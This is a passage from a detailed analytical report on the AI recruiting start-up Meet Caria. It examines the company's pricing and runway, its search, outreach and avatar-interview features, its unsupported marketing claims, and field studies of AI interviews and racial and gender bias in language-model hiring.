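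| Plan | Price on the help page | Monthly allowance | Same use paid in coins | Price in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $390 | 100 profiles, 5 jobs, 30 interviews | $610 | Not listed |
| Pro | $890 | 300 profiles, 10 jobs, 100 interviews | $1,750 | $990 |
| Growth | $1,190 | 500 profiles, 15 jobs, 150 interviews | $2,650 | $1,290 |

The current prices come from Toolradar's *Meet Caria Pricing 2026* (2026). Toolradar says it last checked them on the company's website on 12 November. The allowances have changed too. Pro now includes 15 jobs but only 90 interviews, and Growth includes 25 jobs. A coin, now called a credit, still costs $0.50. Without the Starter plan, a small firm must either pay per use or spend at least $990 a month.

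The company's own example makes a weak case for subscribing. In it, an employer hires ten people a month using 50 profiles, ten interviews and two jobs, which would cost $225 in coins. On its help page, the company still recommends the $890 Pro plan. It also adds $40 to the Starter plan for an extra job, although Starter already includes five.

The example unrealistically assumes that the employer hires everyone it interviews. With ten interviews for each hire, the coins would cost $1,305 and Pro would be much cheaper. So the subscription is better value than paying $12 an interview only for employers that use the AI interviewer heavily.

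Some costs beyond the subscription price are easy to miss. Connecting Meet Caria to an employer's existing applicant tracking system, a feature the company emphasised in its funding announcement, costs $2,000 a year on every plan below Enterprise, the custom-priced plan for large companies. That adds almost a fifth to the cost of a year of Pro at the older monthly price. Subscribers who exceed their allowance pay automatically for the extra use.

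Discounts and refunds make Meet Caria's income harder to predict. Paying annually cuts the older Pro price from $10,680 to $8,900 a year, and subscribers can cancel at any time and get money back for the unused period. Refunds appeal to customers trying out a young company's software, but Meet Caria can't count a full year's subscription as safe income when a customer signs up.

### How long $1 million could last

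Meet Caria's costs are not public, so the table below uses hypothetical monthly costs to estimate its runway (the time before its money runs out). The second column assumes that the company received the full $1 million and has no other income or savings. The last two columns show how many Pro customers would cover the costs.

| Assumed monthly cost | $1 million lasts | Pro customers needed at $890 | Pro customers needed at $990 |
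|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 33 months | 34 | 31 |
| $60,000 | 17 months | 68 | 61 |
| $100,000 | 10 months | 113 | 102 |

Toolradar lists six employees without giving a source. If that is right, spending $60,000 a month would come to $10,000 per employee, including software, computing and every other expense. Spending $30,000 a month is possible if the founders take little pay or most of the developers work in a cheaper country. At $100,000 a month, the company could pay its software staff closer to US salaries.

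Meet Caria would have to spend between about $42,000 and $83,000 a month to make the money last the 12 to 24 months that Carta recommends. If the money arrived on the day of the announcement, a company spending $60,000 a month would run out in early June 2027. At $100,000 a month, it would have run out in mid-November 2026, unless customers or new investors had added money. The price page was still up on 12 November, which is weak evidence of financial health because a website costs very little to keep online.

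The customer numbers in the table are somewhat too low because they leave out the cost of serving customers. Every interview uses computing power, and Meet Caria may also pay other companies for AI models, video avatars and candidate data. If these costs took 30% of each $890 subscription, the company would need 97 Pro customers to cover $60,000 a month instead of 68. If all customers paid the lower annual price, it would need 81 even without those costs.

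Relying on interviews alone would be harder. Meet Caria would have to sell 5,000 a month at $12 each to bring in $60,000, and that is more than twice as many as AINA said it had conducted in total. A few Enterprise contracts could raise revenue quickly, since a single large employer might pay as much as dozens of small ones.

Meet Caria could make the $1 million last longer without breaking even. If it spent $60,000 a month, the money would last about 17 months with no revenue. With 34 Pro customers paying $890 a month, which would cover just over half of those costs, it would last almost 34 months. That is a modest number of customers for software on sale in three regions, but the company has not said how many of its clients, if any, pay.

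## How does Caria find, interview and score candidates?

Caria searches online profiles for people who fit a short description, messages them automatically, interviews them through an animated avatar and gives each one a score. A recruiter sets up these steps and reviews the results. Meet Caria's eight help articles explain what to click but reveal little about how the software ranks and scores candidates. The company advertises "94.7% match accuracy" and interviews with "no bias", but the articles describe no test of either claim.

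The articles appear to date from 2025, so some details may have changed. In September 2026 Toolradar also listed automatically written job descriptions and, on the more expensive plans, coding tests, neither of which appears in the articles.

### Searching for a React developer

MeetCaria's quick-start guide uses the example of a vacancy for a senior developer who works with React, a toolkit for building web pages. The recruiter opens aFinder and types "Senior React developer NYC remote". aFinder ranks the people it finds by relevance, and the recruiter pays a small fee to see each promising candidate's details, including an email address, a phone number, a work history and "skills with depth scores", a term the company does not explain. The recruiter can then download the list or send it to an applicant tracking system.

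In its *Search Tips*, MeetCaria advises customers to use five to ten words and to phrase the search as they would to a human recruiter, and gives "Sales rep who's sold to enterprise in fintech" as one good example. If the results are too junior or too general, the customer adds a word or two and searches again.

Meet Caria calls this "semantic AI". Semantic search compares the meaning of texts, so it can find a suitable profile that shares no words with the query. A language model turns the query and each profile into a vector, or list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software ranks the profiles by how close their vectors are to the query's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

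Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for web development and one for seniority:

| Text | Web development | Seniority | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "Senior React developer" | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Profile: "Lead engineer, built an online shop's web pages" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Profile: "Junior React developer" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Profile: "Senior accountant" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

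These vectors all have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. For the lead engineer, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Semantic search puts her first, although a keyword search for "React" would miss her. But she may never have used React, so the recruiter still has to check. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.

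*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's own version, which compares the query with up to 1.3 billion documents and keeps the closest 1,000. A small language model then reads the top 250 together with the query and ranks them again by how relevant each result is and how likely the searcher is to act on it, for example by sending a message.

aFinder may work in a similar way, or Meet Caria may pay another company for the search. It has not published its method. The welcome article by MeetCaria points readers to a guide called "How aFinder Works", but the help centre index by MeetCaria lists only the search tips under aFinder.

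The method matters because an overall similarity score can hide a missing requirement. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), another account of LinkedIn's search, explains that cosine similarity averages the evidence. Suppose one developer scores 0.95 for role, 0.95 for seniority and 0.2 for location, while a second scores 0.65 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65, but lives in the wrong place. LinkedIn now ranks people by their lowest score on any essential requirement, which would put the second developer first.

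Meet Caria tells customers to put "deal-breakers" in the query because this filters the results at the start. It doesn't say whether aFinder excludes people who fail a deal-breaker or only ranks them lower. A customer could find out by running one of the company's examples, "Engineer security clearance", and counting how many of the top results mention a clearance.

The company also says that its AI can detect traits such as "team player" and "self-starter" in profiles and work histories. This is harder to believe because people write their own profiles, so a search for team players may find those who call themselves team players.

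Meet Caria claims that its database has more than 1.2 billion profiles, whereas Das and colleagues say LinkedIn's people search covers hundreds of millions. Caria would therefore need other sources as well, and Toolradar lists more than 15 databases, including LinkedIn and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Claims this large aren't unusual in the industry. Moonhub, another AI recruiting start-up, told Fortune (2023) that it had built about one billion profiles from public data on LinkedIn, GitHub, Google Scholar and other sites.

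Recruiters may be able to reach far fewer than 1.2 billion people. A developer with pages on LinkedIn, GitHub and X could count as one profile or three, and Meet Caria doesn't say whether it merges such records or how often it updates them.

### What "94.7% match accuracy" could mean

Meet Caria gives 94.7% as a headline figure without defining a match. It could be the share of top results that recruiters considered suitable, or the share of all suitable people that aFinder found. It could also be how often the software agreed with a recruiter's yes or no, which is easy to score well on when few profiles are suitable. If 50 out of 1,000 profiles suit a job, software that rejects all 1,000 is right 95% of the time without finding any suitable candidates.

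The decimal place doesn't imply a large test either, because 18 correct matches out of 19 also comes to 94.7%.

LinkedIn's figures are much easier to interpret. Das and colleagues had a language model grade how well each of the first ten profiles satisfied a search, from 0 to 4, and counted grades of 3 or 4 as relevant. In a live test from April to June 2026, LinkedIn's new search method raised the share of relevant profiles from 63.7% to 79.0% for open-ended searches and from 65.5% to 74.7% for searches for a particular person.

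Das and colleagues also compared the grading model with human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.73, while the experts' agreement with one another was 0.83. In a smaller blinded check of a sample of 50, human graders confirmed the improvement in the first ten results, but put it at 6 percentage points instead of 15.

If Meet Caria's 94.7% measures the same thing, a start-up with perhaps six employees searches far more accurately than LinkedIn searches its own members. Easier test searches or a looser definition of a match could explain the gap. Without knowing the searches, the definition and the number of cases, a buyer should disregard the figure.

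### Messages on days 0, 3 and 7

aHunter contacts the candidates. The recruiter pastes in a job description, and aHunter looks for suitable people itself, so a separate search in aFinder appears to be optional. According to MeetCaria's *How aHunter Works*, it mainly searches LinkedIn, but also GitHub for developers, X, smaller professional networks and the employer's own database if the employer connects it.

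aHunter then writes to each person. The message may refer to their recent work, relevant experience or mutual connections, in a tone that suits their seniority. Anyone who doesn't reply gets a follow-up on day 3 and another on day 7, and the recruiter can add a final message on day 14. aHunter records who opens an email, clicks a link, replies or books an interview. It also compares different versions of the message to see which works better.

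For the React vacancy, a developer might receive a note about her latest GitHub project with a link to the AI interview. Meet Caria says the recruiter spends ten minutes on setup and "then zero", and doesn't mention anyone approving the messages. If the software got the project wrong, the mistake would go out in the employer's name, possibly to hundreds of people. Meet Caria also doesn't explain who answers if a candidate replies with a question about pay.

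The company says aHunter gets replies from 15 to 25% of the people it contacts, compared with 3 to 8% for manual messages. It calls these numbers "industry benchmarks" but gives no source for the manual rate and no campaign data for its own.

Even if both ranges are right, the AI may not be the cause of the increase in replies. Suppose 6% of people reply to a recruiter's first message, and each follow-up gets replies from 6% of those who are still silent. After three messages, 17% will have replied, and after four, 22%. Both figures are within the range Meet Caria claims for aHunter, and neither requires personalisation. Follow-ups probably work less well than first messages, so the real totals would be lower, but an ordinary email scheduler could still achieve some of the increase.

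A fair test would randomly divide the candidates for a job between aHunter and a human recruiter, with the same number of messages for each group. It would also count interested replies separately, because some replies are refusals. Meet Caria also promises that customers will "Reach 3x More Qualified Candidates", but a reply rate can't support that because it doesn't measure whether the people who replied were qualified.

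### The interview with an avatar

aRecruiter runs the interviews. In MeetCaria's *Setting Up Interviews*, the recruiter begins with the job title, department, level and a description of two or three sentences. The next step is to choose one of at least 12 avatars. Alex, the default, is "professional, warm". Taylor is more formal and supposedly suits finance and law, while Morgan has an analytical manner for engineering jobs.

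The recruiter writes three to ten questions or edits a set that the software suggests, and chooses an interview length of 15, 30 or 45 minutes. aRecruiter can detect the candidate's language, or the recruiter can choose one of 27 in advance. By default, aRecruiter asks one or two follow-ups after each question, but the recruiter can turn them off or choose a "deep" interview with three or four.

In a sample recording in the help articles, each main question takes about four minutes. With three or four follow-ups in that time, a candidate would have a minute or less for each answer, so an employer that wants more depth should probably also ask fewer main questions.

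Meet Caria's *How a Recruiter Works* says candidates can interview at any time of day or night, answering the avatar's questions on camera. Meet Caria calls the avatar "consistent" but also says it adapts to what people say. Two React developers may get the same main questions but quite different follow-ups, which makes the interview more natural but the answers harder to compare.

Meet Caria supplies a template invitation to an "AI-powered" interview of about 30 minutes. The invitation doesn't mention that the software will record candidates, score their answers or analyse their tone. The company says candidates are told about the recording before the interview starts. Those who decline to be recorded can't continue, because aRecruiter needs the recording for scoring, and Meet Caria describes no alternative interview.

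After the interview, the recruiter gets a report with scores, a video and a transcript. MeetCaria says in *Replays & Transcripts* that its transcripts are more than 95% accurate. If that refers to words, a 3,000-word transcript could contain up to 150 wrong words. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a misheard "React" could matter because the company encourages recruiters to search transcripts for essential experience.

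The search can also go wrong when the transcript is perfect. A recruiter who searches for "AWS", Amazon's cloud computing service, would presumably also find candidates who said they had never used it. Meet Caria links each result to the matching moment in the video, so the recruiter can check the context.

### How the weights can change the winner

aRecruiter scores candidates on four criteria. The weights in the help articles are 40% for skills, 30% for relevant experience, 20% for communication and 10% for cultural fit, and the employer can change them. Meet Caria doesn't publish the formula that combines them. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum, in which the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

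Total = 0.4 × skills + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × communication + 0.1 × cultural fit

Suppose two React developers receive these scores out of 100:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 80 | 90 |
| Experience | 60 | 80 |
| Communication | 90 | 55 |
| Cultural fit | 70 | 50 |
| Total with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 75 | 76 |
| Total with weights of 30, 20, 30 and 20% | 77 | 69.5 |

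With the listed weights, B wins by one point. If the employer gives more weight to communication and cultural fit, A wins by 7.5 points with the same answers. Even moving three percentage points from skills to communication puts A ahead by 75.3 to 74.95.

Small errors in the scores matter just as much. If B's communication deserved 50 instead of 55, the two candidates would tie at 75. Meet Caria doesn't say how much a score might vary if the same person took the interview twice, so a recruiter can't know whether a one-point lead reflects a real difference. Employers should at least set the weights before they see any results. Otherwise they could adjust them, perhaps unintentionally, until their favourite comes first.

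A weighted sum, like an average in search, lets strength in one area make up for a serious weakness in another. A developer with 40 for skills and 100 for everything else would get 76, the same as B. For a job that requires React, the employer would need a minimum skills score as well as a total, but the help articles don't mention a minimum.

Meet Caria also does not explain how the four scores are calculated, including what earns an 80 for skills or how it keeps skills separate from communication. Someone who explains their work clearly may well get a higher mark for both. Cultural fit is even vaguer. The company's example question is "What motivates you?", but a good answer depends on the employer, and aRecruiter may have only a short description of it. Toolradar reports that customers on the more expensive plans can supply their own scoring criteria, which might help.

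### Tone, filler words and pauses

aRecruiter also reports on how candidates speak. It records "behavioral cues", which the company lists as tone, confidence and clarity. On the Pro plan and above, it labels parts of the interview as positive, neutral, negative or hesitant and plots them on a timeline. Meet Caria suggests that recruiters use the timeline to detect passion for a topic, measure confidence and find areas of discomfort, which it calls "red flags".

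The company doesn't make clear whether the software analyses the candidate's words, voice or face to detect emotional tone. Word analysis could misjudge honest answers to one of Meet Caria's sample questions, which asks candidates to describe a project in which they failed, because those answers would contain plenty of negative words. Voice analysis could mistake a poor microphone or a regional accent for uncertainty, and facial analysis would depend partly on the camera and lighting. The method also affects whether employers may legally use the feature in some places.

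aRecruiter counts filler words such as "um" and "you know" and compares the total with that of an average candidate. Meet Caria says that a high count may indicate nervousness, poor preparation or difficulty communicating. It also warns recruiters not to give the count too much weight, because some excellent candidates use fillers while they think. That is sensible advice, but a recruiter can follow it only if the count isn't already part of the communication score, and the company doesn't say whether it is.

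The software also measures how long a candidate takes to start answering:

- Less than three seconds means "prepared, confident, or impulsive".
- Three to seven seconds means that the candidate is thoughtful.
- More than seven seconds means that the candidate is very deliberate, unsure or facing a language barrier.

These interpretations are so broad that a recruiter could read almost anything into a pause. A quick answer might be a good or bad sign, and a slow internet connection could make it look slow. The last category is the most worrying, because it could penalize someone for working in a second language even when the job doesn't require fast speech.

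### Who can watch the recordings

Caria automatically archives interview videos after two years, although Enterprise customers can change the period. Meet Caria doesn't say what archiving involves or when it permanently deletes videos. Hirevire, another video interview company (unrelated to HireVue), deletes recordings within 90 days by default, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). Even if archiving meant deletion, Caria would keep an unsuccessful applicant's video about eight times as long.

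Recruiters can share an interview video through a link. They choose whether viewers can comment on or download it, and how long the link lasts (24 hours, seven days, 30 days or indefinitely). Hiring managers don't need an account to watch, which is convenient but suggests that anyone who gets a permanent link could watch too.

Downloads create a similar problem, because Caria's storage period doesn't limit how long customers keep their copies. Customers can download the video or just the audio, and Meet Caria suggests including clips in presentations. None of the eight help articles explains how candidates can see their recordings or have them deleted, though the company may handle such requests elsewhere.

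### "87x faster" and "No bias"

Meet Caria says its software is "87x faster than manual recruitment" but doesn't say which tasks it timed. The help articles give times for some individual steps, which readers can use to check how plausible the number is.

The company estimates that interviewing by hand takes a recruiter 30 to 60 minutes per candidate. With aRecruiter, it estimates five minutes of setup and then ten minutes of review per candidate. Ten candidates would take five to ten hours by hand and an hour and 45 minutes with the software, which is roughly three to six times faster. More candidates wouldn't increase the speedup much, and it can never exceed six times because the recruiter still spends ten minutes on each person.

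Outreach could be 87 times faster with aHunter. Meet Caria estimates that writing to 20 people by hand takes two to four hours, while an aHunter campaign takes ten minutes to set up however many people it contacts. By those estimates, aHunter would be 87 times faster for a campaign of somewhere between 73 and 145 people. But a complete hire also involves interviewing, which cannot be 87 times faster by the company's own figures.

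Meet Caria's figure of 87 times faster may refer to the number of days a hire takes, not the recruiter's working hours. Toolradar, citing the company's website, reports that Caria delivers candidates ready for a final interview within 48 hours. If that were 87 times faster than usual, the usual process would take 174 days, or nearly six months. The 48-hour promise also fits poorly with aHunter's schedule, since people who respond to the follow-ups on day 3 or day 7 would miss the deadline.

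The most extreme speed claim, in the advertising text on Founder Lodge, is 300,000 interviews in under an hour. If each interview took 30 minutes, Caria would have to run at least 150,000 video calls at once. At the standard price of $12 each, they would cost $3.6 million, more than the company's $3 million valuation. It seems very unlikely that anyone has tried this.

"No bias" is a different kind of claim, because a single counterexample would disprove it. Meet Caria's article *How aRecruiter Works* begins by promising "No bias", but later says only that standardised scoring "reduces bias". The second claim is more reasonable, because human interviewers get tired and ask different people different questions, and software can avoid some of that.

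But software can also make the same mistake every time. If aRecruiter gave lower scores to people who pause, it would consistently put second-language speakers at a disadvantage. To support even the weaker claim, Meet Caria would have to compare scores and pass rates between groups of similarly qualified candidates, including speakers with different accents, and compare the gaps with those human interviewers produce. The help articles don't report such a comparison or show that the software scores people equally well in all 27 languages.

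### Connected software and the recruiter's decision

Caria connects to employers' applicant tracking systems, including Workday, Greenhouse, Lever, SmartRecruiters, Oracle, SAP and more than 40 others, according to MeetCaria's pricing article. Jobs, candidates, hiring stages and notes sync in both directions. If a recruiter opens the React vacancy in Greenhouse, it should therefore appear in Caria, and a candidate's progress in Caria should appear in Greenhouse.

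Meet Caria also suggests that employers add the interview link to their automatic replies to applicants. This would give everyone a chance to speak, including people whose CVs a recruiter might have dismissed. But applicants could also spend half an hour talking to an avatar before anyone at the company had looked at their application.

Customers can also operate Caria through an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). HiPeople's *MCP* describes the protocol as an open standard for linking AI systems to other tools and data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced it in November 2024. A recruiter could ask Claude to find React developers in New York, and Claude would run the search in Caria. Meet Caria says assistants can search for candidates, schedule interviews and track campaigns "without you lifting a finger".

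That list does not include rejecting candidates, but some competing products offer this option. Anthropic's *Workable*, a page about connecting Claude to the recruitment system of that name, lists tools for moving candidates between stages and disqualifying them. An employer that used both Caria and Workable could tell Claude to disqualify everyone whose Caria score was below 76. Candidate A, who scored 75, would then be rejected without a human having watched her interview.

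Meet Caria doesn't describe Caria as making the final choice. In the quick-start guide, the customer reviews the scored results, and Toolradar says the product frees recruiters to concentrate on final-round interviews. The company's captions on G2 don't explain what changes when a recruiter switches a vacancy from AI to human-led hiring. The help articles don't say whether a low score can automatically move a candidate to a rejected stage. That is probably the most important question for an employer to ask before connecting Caria to its tracking system.

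Before that point, a recruiter has written or approved the questions, set the weights and chosen whose details to reveal in aFinder. aHunter leaves less to the recruiter, since it finds and contacts people on its own. Anyone it overlooks won't hear about the job, and the recruiter won't know whom it missed.

After the interviews, the recruiter's influence depends largely on how much time they spend reviewing them. Meet Caria recommends a ten-minute review, which is too short to watch a 30-minute video even at double speed, so the recruiter has to rely on the score, the transcript or selected clips. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 90 interviews in the current Pro plan would take 15 hours a month. A busy recruiter might open only the ten reports with the highest scores, in which case the software would have rejected the other 80 candidates.

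## Do AI interviews choose well and treat applicants fairly?

Nobody seems to have tested Caria independently, so the evidence comes from other systems. In two field experiments, AI interviews helped employers find more people who did well at the next stage of hiring, but humans made the decisions in both. The evidence on fairness is mixed. Recent language models rarely favour white or male applicants when the CVs are otherwise identical, and some slightly favour Black or female ones. The evidence for judging applicants by their tone or pauses, as Caria does, is much weaker.

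### Phone interviews in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for big US and European companies. The jobs were entry-level and paid about $280 to $435 a month. From March to June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

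The AI interviews took place by phone, without video or an avatar. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and asked its own follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

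| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still at work a month later. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse.

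The AI group's advantage arose before the first day of work. Of the people who accepted an offer, 73% started the job after an AI interview and 69% after a human one. But about 82% of those who started in each group were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, slightly misstates this by saying that people who started the job were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them. The paper's 6% covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

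A month is also a short time to judge an employee. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which makes it less likely that the extra offers went to weaker applicants.

When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience probably helped, because the AI could call them straight after the invitation. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human.

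That difference could matter if employers noticed it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the same experiment to model firms that treat an applicant's choice of interviewer as a sign of ability. In their model, these firms hire more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. An employer that offered a human alternative to Caria's interview could avoid this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

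Applicants were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviews, though they found the AI less natural. In a survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because only 14% of the people invited completed the survey and the 6.0% figure is based on 22 reports.

About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, so Meet Caria's estimate of ten minutes of review per candidate could be too low.

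Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study. The random assignment and the plan he and Henkel registered in advance are still good reasons to trust the main results. Those results are strong evidence that software can conduct a short, standardised interview, but they aren't evidence about automated scoring, because the AI didn't score anyone. Recruiters also gave the interview less weight, and the language test more, when the AI had asked the questions. An employer that used Caria without a separate test wouldn't have that second source of information.

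### Interviews with junior developers

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a system much closer to Caria. It belongs to micro1, an online recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. Candidates talk with the software for 30 to 40 minutes in a recorded interview, which includes a short coding task for technical jobs. The software then rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives a total score out of 100. A recruiter uses this report to draw up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the shortlisted candidates and passes or fails them. In the study's two experiments, the hiring managers did not see the AI reports or know which candidates had come through the AI route.

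The first experiment involved 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job, all of whom had completed the AI interview. For a random half, recruiters saw only the CV and an automatic CV score. For the other half, recruiters also saw the AI report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

The second experiment involved 34,493 applicants for a junior job that required React, the web toolkit named in Meet Caria's example vacancy. About three quarters were invited to the AI interview, and the rest went straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the final interview, 19 of those from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the other group.

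These are large effects from small samples. The difference in the first experiment was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. For the second, the range is about −3 to 43 points, which includes no effect. Recruiters in the AI group also had more applicants to choose from, which Aka and colleagues estimate could account for up to 4.5 points. Neither experiment measured how well anyone did the job.

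The report probably helped because it checked what people claimed on their CVs. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed React, JavaScript or CSS but received the lowest rating for that skill. An independent developer reviewed 60 transcripts, agreed with the software on 96% of the ratings, and was stricter in all seven disagreements. However, the developer only had to decide whether a candidate had shown any skill at all, which is much easier than deciding whether someone deserves 80 or 90 out of 100, the kind of judgement Caria makes.

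Aka and colleagues also tested how well past AI reports predicted who would pass the final interview. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who passed above one who failed. A coin toss would get 0.5. For junior jobs, adding the AI report to the CV and other basic information raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79. For other jobs, it rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The report will therefore probably help less in hiring senior staff, since a long work history is already a useful predictor.

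The biggest drawback was that 75% of people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Their CVs were nearly as good as those of the people who did. Aka and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and others, in which requiring an AI-scored recorded interview cut the continuation rate among applicants by about 53%. The drop was largest among women and the best-qualified applicants.

The interviews also took applicants far more time than they saved recruiters. In the second experiment, applicants spent about 4,170 hours on them and recruiters saved an estimated 78 hours, or one hour for every 53 that applicants spent. The same could happen if employers follow Meet Caria's suggestion to send the interview link to everyone who applies.

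The two systems differ from Caria in ways that affect how far the results carry over:

| | Jabarian and Henkel | Aka and colleagues | Caria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Phone call | Recorded conversation, with a coding task | Video call with an avatar |
| Jobs | Customer service | Mostly junior developers | Any |
| What the AI scores | Nothing | Technical and soft skills | Skills, experience, communication and cultural fit |
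| Who decides | Recruiter | Recruiter, then hiring manager | The customer |

### How much of the benefit is structure?

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed standard. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms a general impression. Aka and colleagues summarise decades of personnel research in which structured assessments predicted job performance better than CVs or unstructured interviews. Employers have mostly saved structured assessments for a few finalists because they take so much staff time.

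Structure helps partly because the questions are more relevant. It also removes noise. If one developer has to explain a difficult bug and another chats about hobbies, the difference in their scores partly reflects the questions. A standard formula in psychology shows how much this matters:

Observed correlation = correlation without noise × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Suppose interview scores without noise would have a correlation of 0.6 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.42. If structuring the interview raises reliability to 0.8, the observed correlation becomes 0.54, although the interviewer is no better at judging people.

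This may explain some of the results from the Philippines. The recruiters already had a guide, but they didn't follow it as closely as the AI did. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Jabarian and Henkel argue in their revised paper that a key advantage of AI is that it makes interviews more consistent while still responding to each applicant.

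I'd be careful about crediting structure with the whole effect, though.

Recruiters ended far more interviews early because the applicant was clearly unsuitable, which also reduced the number of topics covered. The number of topics no longer predicted offers once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores and other differences between applicants.

Both studies would have been better tests with a third group, in which human interviewers had to ask fixed questions and use a scoring guide. In both developer experiments, recruiters in the comparison group saw no interview results, so some of the gain may come from having any early interview about skills, whoever conducts it. An employer whose recruiters now improvise could write five good questions and a scoring guide before paying for any software. AI's main advantage may be making such interviews cheap enough to give to everyone.

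Caria provides only part of this structure, because its follow-ups vary and Meet Caria doesn't publish a scoring standard.

### Race and gender

Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. One profile in each pair had a typically Black name and the other had a typically white name. These were written profiles for entry-level US jobs, so the test is closer to CV screening than to Caria's interviews.

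GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

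Kline, Rose and Walters used almost the same method in an earlier experiment on human employers. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. On this narrow test, some current models are fairer than the average large employer, while others have a gap at least as large in the opposite direction.

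The results also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women. But it cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations repeated the gendered wording of job adverts in male-dominated fields.

More realistic instructions can make the gaps bigger. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models' interview rates for otherwise similar candidates differed by race and gender, by up to 12%, after the researchers added company names, descriptions of company culture and limits such as "only accept candidates in the top 10%". Telling the models to avoid bias no longer solved the problem, but changing their internal calculations reduced the gaps to below 2.5%.

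This matters for Caria because it scores cultural fit and suggests questions based on the employer's description of itself. Meet Caria doesn't say which model it uses, so outsiders can't predict which groups its scores might favour. Only a test of the finished product could support the claim of "No bias".

### Working out an impact ratio

One common test compares how often different groups pass. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose an employer uses Caria to interview 100 men and 80 women, and 40 men and 24 women reach the next round:

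- The men's selection rate is 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.
- The women's selection rate is 24 ÷ 80 = 30%.
- The women's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. It doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may have different qualifications or the numbers may be too small. Here, if two more women had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.81.

The same gap in percentage points can produce very different ratios. If 53% of one group and 50% of another pass, the ratio is 0.94. If a more selective employer passes 13% and 10%, the ratio is 0.77. The gaps of two or three points found with language models could therefore matter a great deal when an employer shortlists only a few people.

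A product that covers several stages also needs a ratio for the whole process. If women's ratio is 0.9 in aFinder's search and 0.85 in the interview, each stage passes the test, but the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which fails.

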